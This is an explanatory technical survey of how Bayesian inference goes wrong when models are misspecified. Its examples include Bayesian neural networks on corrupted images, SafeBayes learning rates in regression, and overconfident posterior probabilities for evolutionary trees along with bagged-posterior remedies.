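The last term is always zero in training, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights, and their difference keeps its prior distribution. Noise makes the pixels unequal, so the difference then affects the prediction. Blurring, shifting or rotating an image tends to preserve patterns such as equal pixels better than noise does. To test the explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The penalised fit lost little accuracy, while the Bayesian average became much less accurate. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

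### Why a linear model is safer

In linear regression with a zero-centred Gaussian prior, the same random weights do much less damage. Let v be a change to the input at right angles to all the training inputs. It changes the prediction by

w·v ~ N(0, α²‖v‖²),

which averages to zero. The Bayesian average therefore predicts the same value as the penalised fit, only with more uncertainty. A linear classifier behaves similarly. If its score is 2 and the random term has standard deviation 3, the average probability falls from 88% to about 72%, but the predicted class stays the same.

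With a ReLU, the random term does not average out. A random term with standard deviation 3 raises a unit's average output from 1 to 1.76 if its input should be 1, and from 0 to 0.76 if its input should be −1. Later layers then receive signals unlike any in training.

A Bayesian could defend the posterior because the training images contain no information about the effect of light at the edges. Izmailov and colleagues reply that the corrupted digits are still clearly recognisable, so a good model should not be so uncertain about them. The prior also leaves out the analyst's knowledge that a pixel that never varied in training is unlikely to matter much.

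Their proposed prior expresses this by giving the first layer's weights the distribution N(0, aΣ + εI), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. A weight on a pixel that was always dark in training then has variance ε. With ε = 0.0001, the random term in the example would have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3. For a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every small patch of the image, Σ is the covariance of the patches. This prior raised such a network's accuracy on noisy MNIST images from 32.7% to 58.3%.

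The new prior addresses only one kind of failure. It helped little with fog or other changes in average brightness, so Izmailov and colleagues proposed a second prior that keeps the sum of the weights in each patch near zero. In another test, ten pixels revealed the correct label in training but not at test time. With a fully connected network, the first new prior lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because those pixels varied a lot in training and therefore got large prior variances. Laplace and Student-t priors did not solve the problem of corrupted images, and cooling helped mainly with noise.

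Small training sets can leave the posterior the same as the prior in many directions, even if the test images are ordinary. With 50 MNIST training images, the penalised fit was 66.4% accurate and the Bayesian average 53.4%. With 1,000 images, both were about 90% accurate.

### Overconfidence in logistic regression

A Bayesian average can do better than a single penalised fit when the model and prior are right, although the comparisons above seem to favour the single fit. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) derives exact results showing this for logistic regression, which is a neural network without hidden layers. The results apply as the number of weights d and the number of observations n grow with n/d fixed. The true weights are independent N(0, 1), the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/d, and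 each label is the sign of the true score after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ.

The analyst fits a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Let q be the average squared fitted weight, and let m be the average product of fitted and true weights. For a new input with fitted score z, the true score is Gaussian with mean (m/q)z and variance 1 − m²/q. When the fitted model states a probability p, z is log(p/(1 − p)), so the actual probability is

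Φ( (m/q) log(p/(1 − p)) / √(1 − m²/q + τ²) ),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Overconfidence is the difference between p and this value.

For n/d = 10 and τ = 0.5, Clarté and colleagues report a test error of 17.4% for a fit with almost no penalty, which implies that m²/q is about 0.91. The table keeps the direction of the fitted weights fixed and changes only their size.

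| Root mean square fitted weight | Actual frequency when the model states 90% |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 99.5% |
| 2.8 | 90% |
| 3.5 | 85% |
| 5.6 | 74% |

These changes don't affect which class the model predicts, so an accuracy test would not reveal them. The Bayesian average has an error of 17.3%, almost the same as the single fit, but its probabilities are calibrated. If the analyst knew the true direction, the best size would be about 3.4. Uncertainty about the direction reduces the best size to 2.8, and the Bayesian average makes this reduction automatically.

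With too few observations and almost no penalty, the single fit is severely overconfident. At τ = 2, when n/d is below about 2.4, some set of weights classifies all the training data correctly, and the fitted weights grow without limit as the penalty approaches zero. Outcomes to which the model gives a probability of 75% then happen only about half the time. A stronger penalty, which corresponds to a narrower Gaussian prior, reduces the overconfidence and eventually causes underconfidence. Choosing the penalty to minimise the logistic loss on held-out data usually gives less overconfident probabilities than choosing it to minimise the number of errors.

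The guarantee for the Bayesian average depends on knowing the distribution of the true weights and the noise level. Even the average over cases can hide large errors, because inputs with the same stated probability can have quite different true probabilities. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) extends the analysis to models that first pass the inputs through random nonlinear functions, and again finds very similar test errors for Bayesian and standard classifiers. It also examines temperature scaling, which divides a fitted model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. In the table, dividing the scores by 2 would correct the fit whose weights are twice the best size, without sampling from a posterior.

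## Linear regression when the noise is uneven

Researchers still disagree about whether the prior or the likelihood causes the trouble in Bayesian neural networks. The cause is known in the regression simulations of Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, because they introduced the error on purpose. The prior is ordinary and the model contains the true regression line; only the assumption about the noise is wrong. The 2017 journal version, which has the same title, reports fewer experiments and explains the failure more precisely.

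Linear regression predicts an outcome Y from predictors X₁, …, X_p:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β_pX_p + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

In the standard model, the noise has the same variance σ² in every observation. In the main experiment, each observation is generated by first flipping a fair coin. On tails, the predictors are independent standard Gaussians, and Y is 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, the outcome and all the predictors are zero. These zeros lie on the true regression line, so they look easy to fit.

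The analyst does not know how many predictors matter, and considers models that use the first p of them, with p running from 0 to 50 or from 0 to 100. The prior probability of a model falls slowly as p grows. Within each model, the coefficients have independent N(0, σ²) priors, and σ² has an inverse gamma prior, a common choice for variances, with a scale of 1/40. (The journal article prints the scale as 40, but Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* gives 1/40.)

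The model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence has four predictors with coefficients of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and 0. It makes the best possible predictions of Y, and its noise variance equals its actual mean squared error. If the posterior concentrated on this model, the wrong noise assumption would hardly matter for prediction.

### What happened in the simulations

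Grünwald and van Ommen measured the squared prediction error, the number of predictors in the most probable model, and the ratio of the real squared error to the error the posterior predicts. They averaged each over 30 runs.

Up to about 100 observations, the squared error of standard Bayesian inference was about three times that of the best model. Its most probable model had far too many predictors, and its real error was larger than the error it predicted, so the posterior was overconfident.

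They then ran the same method with the same priors on data without zeros, where every observation had noise variance 1/40. The method did very well on all three measures, and its results were almost the same whether the largest model had 50 or 100 predictors. On the data with zeros, the posterior eventually recovered in both cases, but it needed many more observations when the largest model had 100 predictors.

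### How the zeros reward overfitting

A calculation for a typical sample shows how such harmless-looking data can do this. Bayes' rule compares models by the probability each gave to the data, averaged over its prior. Leaving out the intercept, the logarithm of this probability for the model with p predictors is, up to a constant,

−½ log det(I + XᵀX) − (1 + n/2) log(1/40 + S_p/2).

Here X is the table of predictor values, and S_p is the smallest possible sum of the squared residuals and squared coefficients. The determinant penalises extra predictors, while the last term rewards a closer fit. An observation of zeros changes neither XᵀX nor S_p but adds one to n, so it increases the reward for fitting the other observations closely without changing the penalty.

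With 50 noisy observations, S_p is typically about 2.34 for four predictors and 0.36 for fifty. The table compares the two models, in nats.

| | 50 noisy observations | 50 noisy observations and 50 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for 46 extra predictors | −72 | −72 |
| Reward for the closer fit | +46 | +90 |
| Balance in favour of fifty predictors | −26 | +18 |

The balance varies a lot from sample to sample, but the zeros typically reverse it. The prior makes four predictors 42 times as probable as fifty, a difference of only 3.7 nats in log probability.

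The fifty-predictor model then has a mean squared error of about 0.10, four times the minimum of 0.025. Its predicted error is only 0.018, because the close fit and the zeros both lower its estimate of σ².

Recovery begins once the noisy observations far outnumber the coefficients, because the large model can no longer fit those observations so closely. With 200 observations, half of them zeros, the balance is about 36 nats against a model with 50 predictors but about 38 nats in favour of one with 100. Adding useless predictors therefore delays recovery.

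### Bad models that predict well together

The failure is surprising because Bayesian predictions come with a guarantee that holds even for wrong models. The guarantee concerns log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the density a prediction gave to the outcome. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a 1998 result by Andrew Barron showing that if the prior puts enough probability near the best model, the expected total log loss of the Bayesian predictions exceeds that of the best model by at most a small amount, which here grows like log n.

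The guarantee covers the predictive distribution, which averages the models over the posterior, but not the individual models in that average. The table shows approximate log losses for the next observation, based on the fifty-predictor model's posterior after a typical sample of 50 observations, half of them zeros.

| Prediction from | If it is a zero | If it is noisy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
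| The best single model | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 |
| One random draw from the posterior | −2.1 | 36 | 17 |
| The average over the posterior | −2.1 | 0.44 | −0.84 |

A draw from the posterior has a noise variance of about 0.002 everywhere, which suits the zeros but is far too small for the noisy observations, which the draw misses by many standard deviations. However, the draws have very different coefficients, so their predictions differ wherever the predictors are not zero. Averaging these predictions gives a distribution with variance 0.002 at the zeros and about 0.06 elsewhere, which is much closer to the real pattern of noise than any constant variance could be. Although almost every model in the average predicts very badly on its own, the average predicts better than the best single model by about 0.4 nats per observation.

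When a mixture of models has lower log loss than the best single model, Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because log loss is also the length of the code needed to store the data. The posterior need not concentrate on the best model while the mixture predicts better. The mixture's low log loss does not make its predicted mean of Y more accurate, and squared error measures the accuracy of that mean.

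Hypercompression is also evidence that the prior or model is wrong. If the data came from the prior and model, the probability that the Bayesian predictions would beat the true parameter value by K nats in total is at most e^(−K). In one simulated run, the lead over the best model passed 30 nats after about 90 observations. Under the analyst's assumptions, a lead that large has a probability below one in ten trillion.

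This failure can happen only if some average of the models is closer to the truth than every single model. Averaging two regression lines always gives another line, but an average of constant-variance Gaussians need not be Gaussian or have constant variance, so the failure can occur in linear regression. Grünwald and van Ommen call the misspecification benign if no average is closer to the truth than the best single model.

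### Simulation evidence and proof

The word "inconsistency" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports. Consistency concerns what happens as data accumulate without limit, and in every experiment with a finite list of predictors the posterior eventually recovered, as a theorem by De Blasi and Walker implies it must. With an infinite list, the conditions of that theorem fail. Because recovery comes later with 100 predictors than with 50, the paper conjectures that with infinitely many it would never come, but acknowledges that this is unproved.

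Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that Bayesian inference under a wrong model can stay bad no matter how much data it gets, but their proof is for a classification problem that Grünwald and van Ommen describe as more artificial. For regression, we have simulation evidence of a serious failure at sample sizes that analysts actually have, and a plausible conjecture about what happens as the sample grows without bound. If the noise model is right and a finite number of predictors is enough, existing theorems show that including an infinite list of predictors does no harm.

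### Making the data count for less

The proposed repair is a learning rate, an exponent η below 1 on the likelihood:

p_η(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ)^η.

In the calculation with 50 zeros and 50 noisy observations, a learning rate of η = 0.5 reduces the reward for the closer fit from 90 to 36 nats and the penalty from 72 to 58. The four-predictor model is then favored by 22 nats. The zeros had doubled the apparent number of observations, and this learning rate offsets the doubling.

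Grünwald and van Ommen also give a more general argument. For each parameter value θ, they multiply the true density of the data by the ratio p(y | x, θ)/p(y | x, θ*) raised to the power η, where θ* is the best value. At θ* the ratio is 1, so this new family contains the true density. If η is small enough that every member has total probability at most 1, the family is a correct model, and applying ordinary Bayes' rule to it gives exactly the posterior with learning rate η. The usual convergence theorems for correct models then apply, though convergence is slower by a factor of about 1/η.

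Strictly, no positive η satisfies that condition for the data with zeros, because the density a model gives to an exact zero can grow without limit as its variance approaches 0. According to the paper, the argument needs some modification in such cases.

The right η depends on the unknown truth. Their method for choosing it, SafeBayes, tries 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value it does the following:

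1. Compute the posterior with that learning rate from the first i − 1 observations.
2. Calculate the log loss that a single random draw from this posterior would have on observation i, averaged over the draws.
3. Repeat for every i and add up the losses.

SafeBayes then chooses the η with the smallest total. Because the second step scores each draw separately, a collection of bad models can't score well just because their mixture predicts well. Using the log loss of the averaged prediction instead would amount to learning η by the usual Bayesian methods, which tend to choose a value near 1, where hypercompression makes the predictions look excellent. A second version of SafeBayes scores the single model at the posterior mean of the parameters, and neither version was clearly better.

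In a simpler example, the true curve is flat at zero and the analyst fits 100 points with polynomials of degree up to 50. About half of the points are at (0, 0). The standard posterior mean swung up and down between the points, while SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and gave a nearly correct curve. SafeBayes also set η close to 0.4 in most runs of the main experiment, where it quickly found the right number of predictors. It needed about twice as many observations there as in the experiment without zeros, as expected when half the observations carry almost no information. When the noise model was right, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes at selecting and averaging models.

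The theory of SafeBayes has gaps. The η that SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the data, even when the order is meaningless. According to the supplement, the existing proof requires bounded density ratios between models, a condition that fails for Gaussian regression, and it covers an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, not the final posterior.

### A design chosen to hurt

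Grünwald and van Ommen admit that the design is "evilly chosen" and that an analyst would probably notice the problem. Under Gaussian noise, two outcomes of exactly zero have probability zero, but this data has dozens. Anyone who plotted the data would remove the zeros or let the noise variance depend on the predictors. In the polynomial example, standard Bayes did very well when trained without the zeros.

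They tried many variations to see how much depends on the details:

- When only a quarter of the observations were zeros, the errors were smaller and recovery came sooner.
- When the easy observations were not exactly zero but had predictors and noise a fifth of the usual size, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale.
- When the true coefficients were ten times as large, standard Bayes recovered soon after 50 observations and was about as accurate as SafeBayes.
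- A published recommendation for setting wider priors in larger models worked well with half zeros. With three quarters zeros, the errors were 20 times larger than in the main experiment.

Three well-known non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model (AIC, BIC and cross-validation) also had severe problems with these data, and none matched SafeBayes with fewer than 150 observations. So the noise assumption causes part of the trouble, whichever method the analyst uses. But in ridge regression, which keeps all 50 predictors and shrinks their coefficients, cross-validation on squared error worked well for choosing the amount of shrinkage, while empirical Bayes failed.

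The evidence on real data is mixed. The 2014 report cites a master's thesis in which standard Bayes did somewhat better than a hybrid of two SafeBayes methods on most data sets. The 2017 article cites later work by De Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better on several. The milder variations are the best reason to take the problem seriously, because an instrument that is nearly idle half the time could produce similar data without any exact zeros. For an analyst who can improve the model, SafeBayes is probably most useful as a diagnostic. According to the supplement, a chosen η far below 1 means the model cannot be right as it stands.

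### One exponent for several parameters

A wrong model can distort the interval for each parameter differently, as in Shalizi's mixture example. Jewson points out that a single exponent therefore cannot, in general, match the sandwich variance (the real variance of the estimates) for all parameters.

For example, suppose the analyst of the data with zeros already knows which four predictors matter and has a large sample. The zeros carry no information about the coefficients, and the other observations have twice the assumed noise variance, so the real variance of each estimated coefficient is twice its posterior variance. For the intercept, the quiet and noisy observations balance out, and the posterior variance is correct. The real variance of the estimate of σ² is 2.5 times the posterior variance. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

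| Parameter | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of a predictor | 83% | 95% | 97% |
| Intercept | 95% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Noise variance | 78% | 92% | 95% |

Each parameter needs its own learning rate. The errors in the table are modest, and an analyst who cares mainly about the coefficients might accept η = 0.5. But a different error in the noise model could require η above 1 for one parameter and below 1 for another, and a value between the two would make the second parameter's interval too narrow.

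Jewson describes methods that instead adjust the shape of the log-likelihood so that, in large samples, the posterior variance matches the sandwich variance for all parameters. These methods correct the posterior's width. Grünwald and van Ommen observe that an earlier sandwich correction would leave the posterior mean unchanged in their experiments, so the squared prediction error would not change either.

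### Replacing the likelihood

A more radical repair changes what the posterior tries to fit. Among all distributions Q over the parameters, the Bayesian posterior is the one that minimises

(average over Q of −log p(y | θ)) + (Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior).

Jewson explains that this description still makes sense when the model is wrong, and that it lets the analyst replace −log p(y | θ) with another loss ℓ(y, θ). The solution is then proportional to p(θ) e^(−ℓ(y, θ)), which is called a generalised or Gibbs posterior. The new loss can measure what the analyst cares about, such as the number of classification errors. Log loss is very sensitive to outliers because it grows without bound as the density of an observation approaches zero, and a different loss can limit their influence.

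With squared error as the loss, the zeros add the same amount for every choice of coefficients, so they no longer favor overfitting. But the analyst has to calibrate the scale of the loss, because multiplying it by 10 makes the posterior much narrower without changing which parameter value is best. Jewson lists several ways to do this, including matching the variation between resampled data sets and aiming directly at 95% coverage. Squared error with a fixed scale is equivalent to a Gaussian likelihood with a fixed variance, and Grünwald and van Ommen found that standard model averaging did work when they fixed the variance well above its best value.

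Losses designed for outliers would be a poor choice here, because they can make the problems caused by uneven noise worse. One popular family, based on the β-divergence, gives little weight to observations that are improbable under the model. With half the data exactly zero and σ² unknown, the total loss can fall without limit as σ² approaches 0, because the model fits the zeros perfectly and the loss gives the noisy half little weight.

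### Posteriors that aim at prediction

SafeBayes prevents a mixture of bad models from getting credit for its joint predictions. Predictively oriented posteriors take the opposite approach and make the mixture's predictions the goal. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, compare the two definitions. Both choose a distribution Q by minimising a loss plus the divergence of Q from the prior, and the losses are

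- Bayes: −Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ),
- predictively oriented: −Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ).

The objectives that define the Bayesian posterior and the predictively oriented posterior differ only in the order of the logarithm and the integral. In Shalizi's mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the Bayesian posterior for μ concentrates at 0. As data accumulate, the predictively oriented posterior would put half its probability near −1 and half near 1, which reproduces the true distribution.

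A learning rate does not have this effect, because the posterior still narrows to a point as data accumulate. White, Bandy and Portone (2025) illustrate the problem in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* by fitting a straight line to noisy data from a sine curve. As the number of observations grows from 15 to 250, the standard posterior concentrates on one wrong line. With a fixed η of 0.4, 250 observations would count as 100. In a simulation of a contaminant spreading through porous ground, White and colleagues found that the predictively oriented approach gave better predictive uncertainties, as well as less biased parameter estimates when they added terms for the missing physics.

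In the regression with zeros, such a posterior would probably keep the coefficients spread out however much data arrived, because varied coefficients with a small σ² reproduce the low variance at the zeros and the higher variance elsewhere. This spread is useful for predicting Y, but it does not measure uncertainty about the best coefficients.

Liu and colleagues use the difference between the two posteriors to check the model. If the model is right, both should concentrate on the true parameter value, so a clear disagreement is evidence of misspecification. For small problems, they turn this check into a formal test by simulating data sets from the fitted model to see how much disagreement would arise by chance. They prove that, under certain conditions, the test has the intended false alarm rate in large samples for regression models that are linear in their parameters.

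Liu and colleagues' main application is seismic tomography, which maps the speed of seismic waves underground from their travel times between sources and sensors. The usual checks are difficult in this field because each evaluation of the likelihood requires solving a differential equation, the measurements are too dependent on each other to hold some out easily, and building a rival model means working out new physics. Liu and colleagues compute both posteriors with nearly the same code, which moves a set of sample points step by step towards the solution. The predictively oriented version only adds a weight to each observation, equal to p(yᵢ | θ) divided by the mixture's density for yᵢ.

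In their case study, comparing the two posteriors by eye distinguished a correct model from models that had the sensors in the wrong places. The formal test would have taken too much computation, so the visual comparison's false alarm rate is unknown. The comparison also detects only errors that a mixture can reduce. If the data have variance 1/4 and the model is N(μ, 1), the predictions are already too wide, and mixing several values of μ can only widen them. Both posteriors would then concentrate on the same value, and the comparison would not reveal that the assumed variance is four times too large.

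## Choosing between two wrong models: evolutionary trees

In the regression with zeros, the posterior was spread over many bad models. A posterior can also concentrate on one bad model, and if several are equally bad, which one it concentrates on depends on random variation in the data. The simplest case is Shalizi's first example in *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises*. The data again come from the equal mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), with mean 0 and variance 2. But the analyst considers only two hypotheses, that all the data come from N(−1, 1) or that all come from N(1, 1), and gives each a prior probability of 1/2.

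An observation x changes the log odds in favour of N(1, 1) by

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x.

After n observations with sum z, the log odds are 2z. The sum is a random walk with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2n), so the log odds have standard deviation 2√(2n), which is 89 for n = 1,000. One hypothesis has a posterior probability above 99% whenever the log odds are above 4.6 or below −4.6.

| Observations | Standard deviation of the log odds | Data sets that give one hypothesis over 99% |
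|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 61% |
| 100 | 28 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 89 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,800 | 99.9% |

Two analysts with separate large data sets will reach opposite conclusions about half the time. If one analyst collects 1,000 observations and then adds another 1,000, the favoured hypothesis changes about one time in four. Before seeing any data, the analyst predicts the next observation with an equal mixture of the two hypotheses, which is the true distribution, and learning from the data makes this prediction wrong.

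### Why more data makes it worse

The random walk spreads out as data accumulate, while the log odds needed for 99% posterior probability stay at 4.6. The walk has no drift because the analyst has excluded μ = 0 and the two remaining values are equally far from the truth. If one hypothesis were closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the log odds would also drift towards it in proportion to n. The drift would eventually exceed the noise, which grows only like √n, and the posterior would concentrate on that hypothesis, as it did on the pseudo-true value μ = 0 under the Gaussian prior.

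An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie causes similar trouble. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two hypotheses about its probability of heads, 0.42 and 0.6. Because 0.42 is closer to the true value of 0.5, its posterior probability approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows.

| Tosses | Data sets that give 0.42 over 99% | Data sets that give 0.6 over 99% |
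|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

As the sample size grows, strong support for the worse hypothesis first becomes more common and then becomes rare. Yang and Zhu found that it occurs in more than 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. They add that it does not occur when both hypotheses are wrong in the same direction, for example when they are 0.4 and 0.42.

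### How biologists compare trees

A phylogenetic tree shows how species descend from common ancestors. To infer one, biologists align corresponding DNA sequences from several species, so that each column, or site, holds one nucleotide per species. A tree, its branch lengths and a model of how DNA changes determine the probability of every possible column. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed columns, then averaging the product over a prior for the branch lengths, gives the probability of the data under that tree. Bayes' rule then gives each tree a posterior probability.

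Four species have three possible trees, if we ignore the root's position and assume that each lineage splits in two. The true tree is among them, but the model of DNA change is always a simplification, so every combination of tree and model is wrong.

Yang and Zhu classify comparisons between two equally good models by whether the best-fitting versions of the models differ.

| Models | Posterior probability of one model in large data sets | Yang and Zhu's label |
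|---|---|---|
| Identical, or overlapping around the best fit | Settles on one value, such as 1/2 | Good |
| Separate, but with best fits that coincide in the limit | Varies between 0 and 1 from one data set to the next | Bad |
| Equally wrong, with different best fits | Close to 0 or close to 1, each half the time | Ugly |

Their example of the "bad" case is an unbiased balance whose errors follow N(0, 1). In one model the balance has a negative bias, and in the other it has a positive one. With the right error variance, the posterior probability of a positive bias is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation a third of the real one, one model or the other gets a posterior probability above 99% in 44% of data sets. Yang and Zhu consider this less serious in theory, because the estimated bias will be close to zero under both models, and the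 analyst should be able to see from this that they barely differ.

They argue that real tree comparisons resemble the "ugly" case. In one simulation, four species split from their common ancestor at the same moment, so none of the three trees is better than the others. Some DNA sites changed faster than others, but the fitted model assumed one rate for all. Under this model, each tree fits best with an internal branch of length 0.0104, although the true length is zero, so the three trees remain different however much data there is. In another simulation, one tree was correct, but its internal branch was very short.

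| Sites | No tree is better: one tree gets over 99% | One tree is correct: a wrong tree gets over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 77% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 0% |

### Near-certain support for conflicting trees

Biologists had noticed the overconfidence long before this explanation. The first Bayesian tree calculation, in 1996, used 739 sites from five species of great apes and gave a plausible tree a probability of 0.9999, which Yang and Zhu call uncomfortably high. Most published probabilities are now 100%, so biologists often print only the lower ones. Analyses of the same species can also produce different trees, each with very high probability, depending on the model, the other species included, or whether the analyst uses protein sequences or the DNA that encodes them.

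*Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* (Mar, Harlow and Ragan, 2005) compared posterior probabilities with the bootstrap. The bootstrap resamples the sites with replacement many times and counts how often a group of species reappears in the best tree. On real protein data, the posterior probability reached 100% for groups that appeared in about 80% of the trees built from resampled sites.

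These conflicts are evidence of overconfidence, but Yang and Zhu did not test their explanation on real data. They consider a rival explanation, that neighbouring sites evolve together and so carry less information than the model assumes. This dependence should be stronger in protein-coding genes, but they report more extreme probabilities for noncoding DNA. Some conflicts may also be real, because different genes can have different histories.

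The same pattern appears outside biology. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, in which one version had a posterior probability of 99%. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resampled data sets, one version had a posterior probability over 99%, but it was not always the same version, and five different versions reached that level at least once. In a brain-imaging study, the posterior conclusively supported one region as the place where signals from speech entered a network, but with some resampled data sets it conclusively supported another.

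For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues derived how much the log odds vary between data sets. The log odds vary more when the models' predictions are far apart, when the models are flexible in different ways, and when they underestimate the noise. In Shalizi's example, moving the two hypotheses from ±1 to ±0.1 would reduce the standard deviation of the log odds after 1,000 observations from 89 to 9. Comparing a few very different models is therefore riskier than comparing many similar ones.

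### Is the posterior at fault?

In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, the philosopher Autzen (2018) argues that as data accumulate, a good method should become indifferent between two false models equally far from the truth, or at least that strong support for either one should become rare. Autzen proves that Bayesian inference fails both tests for a fair coin when one model contains all biases towards heads beyond some minimum and the other contains the matching biases towards tails.

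A Bayesian can answer that the posterior gives the probability that each model is true, assuming that one of them is. Yang and Zhu mention this view, which attributes the polarised probabilities to the user's failure to include the true model. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* defends comparing wrong models on other grounds. It interprets the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to the data, as a measure of which model predicted those data better. This interpretation is also correct in Shalizi's example, where N(1, 1) does predict the data better whenever the sum is positive. But that advantage is due to chance in the sample, and a biologist who reports a tree with 100% probability is making a claim about the species' history.

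Checking the models against the data would expose the mistake in the toy example. If N(1, 1) were true, the sum of 1,000 observations would be about 1,000, give or take 32, whereas the actual sum is typically within 100 of zero. Phylogeneticists also use such checks, but three decades of work on better models have not produced a correct one.

Some have instead proposed changing the prior. One option is to give some probability to trees in which several lineages split at once. Yang and Zhu object that such trees may be biologically implausible. This prior would also fail in their simulation with uneven rates because, under the wrong model, a tree with an internal branch of length 0.0104 fits better than the true tree, which has no internal branch. Another option is to make the prior favour shorter internal branches as the data set grows, but a prior that depends on the sample size is not Bayesian.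 With either change, the posterior is extremely sensitive to the details of the prior.

### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, develop a remedy that phylogeneticists had first suggested in 2002 and 2003. It works as follows:

1. Draw M observations with replacement from the original n.
2. Compute the posterior probability of each model from this new data set.
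3. Repeat about 100 times and average the probabilities.

In Shalizi's example with M = n, the sum of a resampled data set is approximately Gaussian with mean z and variance 2n. Nearly every resampled data set gives one hypothesis almost all the probability, so the average probability of N(1, 1) is close to the share of positive resampled sums, which is Φ(z/√(2n)). If z = 45 after 1,000 observations, the ordinary posterior gives N(−1, 1) a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, while the bagged posterior gives it 16%.

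| Method, for 1,000 observations | Middle 95% of results for N(1, 1) | Data sets that give one hypothesis over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | practically 0 to 1 | 96% |
| Bagged, M = 1,000 | 0.025 to 0.975 | 2% |
| Bagged, M = 708 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.6% |
| Bagged, M = 178 | 0.20 to 0.80 | practically 0% |

The smaller values of M are n^0.95, which is Huggins and Miller's default, and n^0.75, which they suggest when the models are clearly wrong and there is plenty of data. They prove that with M = n the bagged probability of each of two equally wrong models is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in large samples, and that it converges to 1/2 if M grows more slowly than n but faster than √n.

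They tested bagging on mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, for which there are about 316 billion possible trees. They fitted four models of DNA change and one of protein change, and compared the sets of trees that held 99% of the probability under each. With the ordinary posterior, the simplest DNA model shared at most 0.2% of its probability with any other model. With bagging, every pair of models overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Bagging also made the results from two halves of the DNA more consistent.

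Posteriors from different models can agree merely because each spreads its probability over many trees. To check for this, Huggins and Miller compared the bagged posteriors with the ordinary posterior of the most flexible DNA model, which put 99% of its probability on two trees. The bagged posteriors of all the DNA models gave those two trees substantial probability, so vagueness alone doesn't explain their agreement. Nobody knows the true whale tree for certain, however, so the test measures whether the results are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

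### What bagging costs

Computing a hundred posteriors takes a hundred times as much computation as one, though they can run in parallel. Bagging also weakens justified conclusions. Suppose the hypotheses are N(−0.05, 1) and N(0.05, 1), the second is true, and 1,000 observations sum to 50, a typical value. The ordinary posterior gives the true hypothesis a probability of 99.3%. Bagging reduces this to about 92% with M = 1,000, 87% with M = 708 and 66% with M = 178. The analyst has to choose M without knowing how wrong the models are. Huggins and Miller's theory also covers only independent observations.

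Bagging corrects for chance differences between data sets, so it cannot correct an error that biases the result the same way in every data set. A well-known example in phylogenetics is long-branch attraction, in which two lineages that have each changed a lot appear more closely related than they are. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* cites an analysis by Susko of four species that split at the same moment, two of them on long branches. As the sequences grew longer, the posterior tended to favour the tree that wrongly pairs those two. The same paper reports that tree probabilities are accurate on average when the priors exactly match the simulated conditions, as Bayesian theory guarantees.

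Lanfear and Hahn point out that very large data sets have so little sampling variation that the bootstrap, like the posterior, gives uniformly high support and is therefore less useful. A bagged posterior would give one tree equally high support if a wrong model consistently favoured it. Thomson and Brown (2022), in *On the Need for New Measures of Phylogenomic Support*, trace the problem to statistical procedures developed when data were much more limited.

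### Recent work on tree support

Overconfidence can also arise when there is little data about each branch. Howard-Snyder, Dumm and colleagues (2025), in *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data*, simulated the evolution of SARS-CoV-2, where neighbouring virus samples often differ by one mutation or none. They tested how well several methods estimate support for clades. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. For each method, they compared the support it gave to clades with how often those clades were in the simulated tree. When MrBayes, a standard Bayesian program, gave clades probabilities between about 0.4 and 0.95, they were in the simulated tree less often than those probabilities implied.

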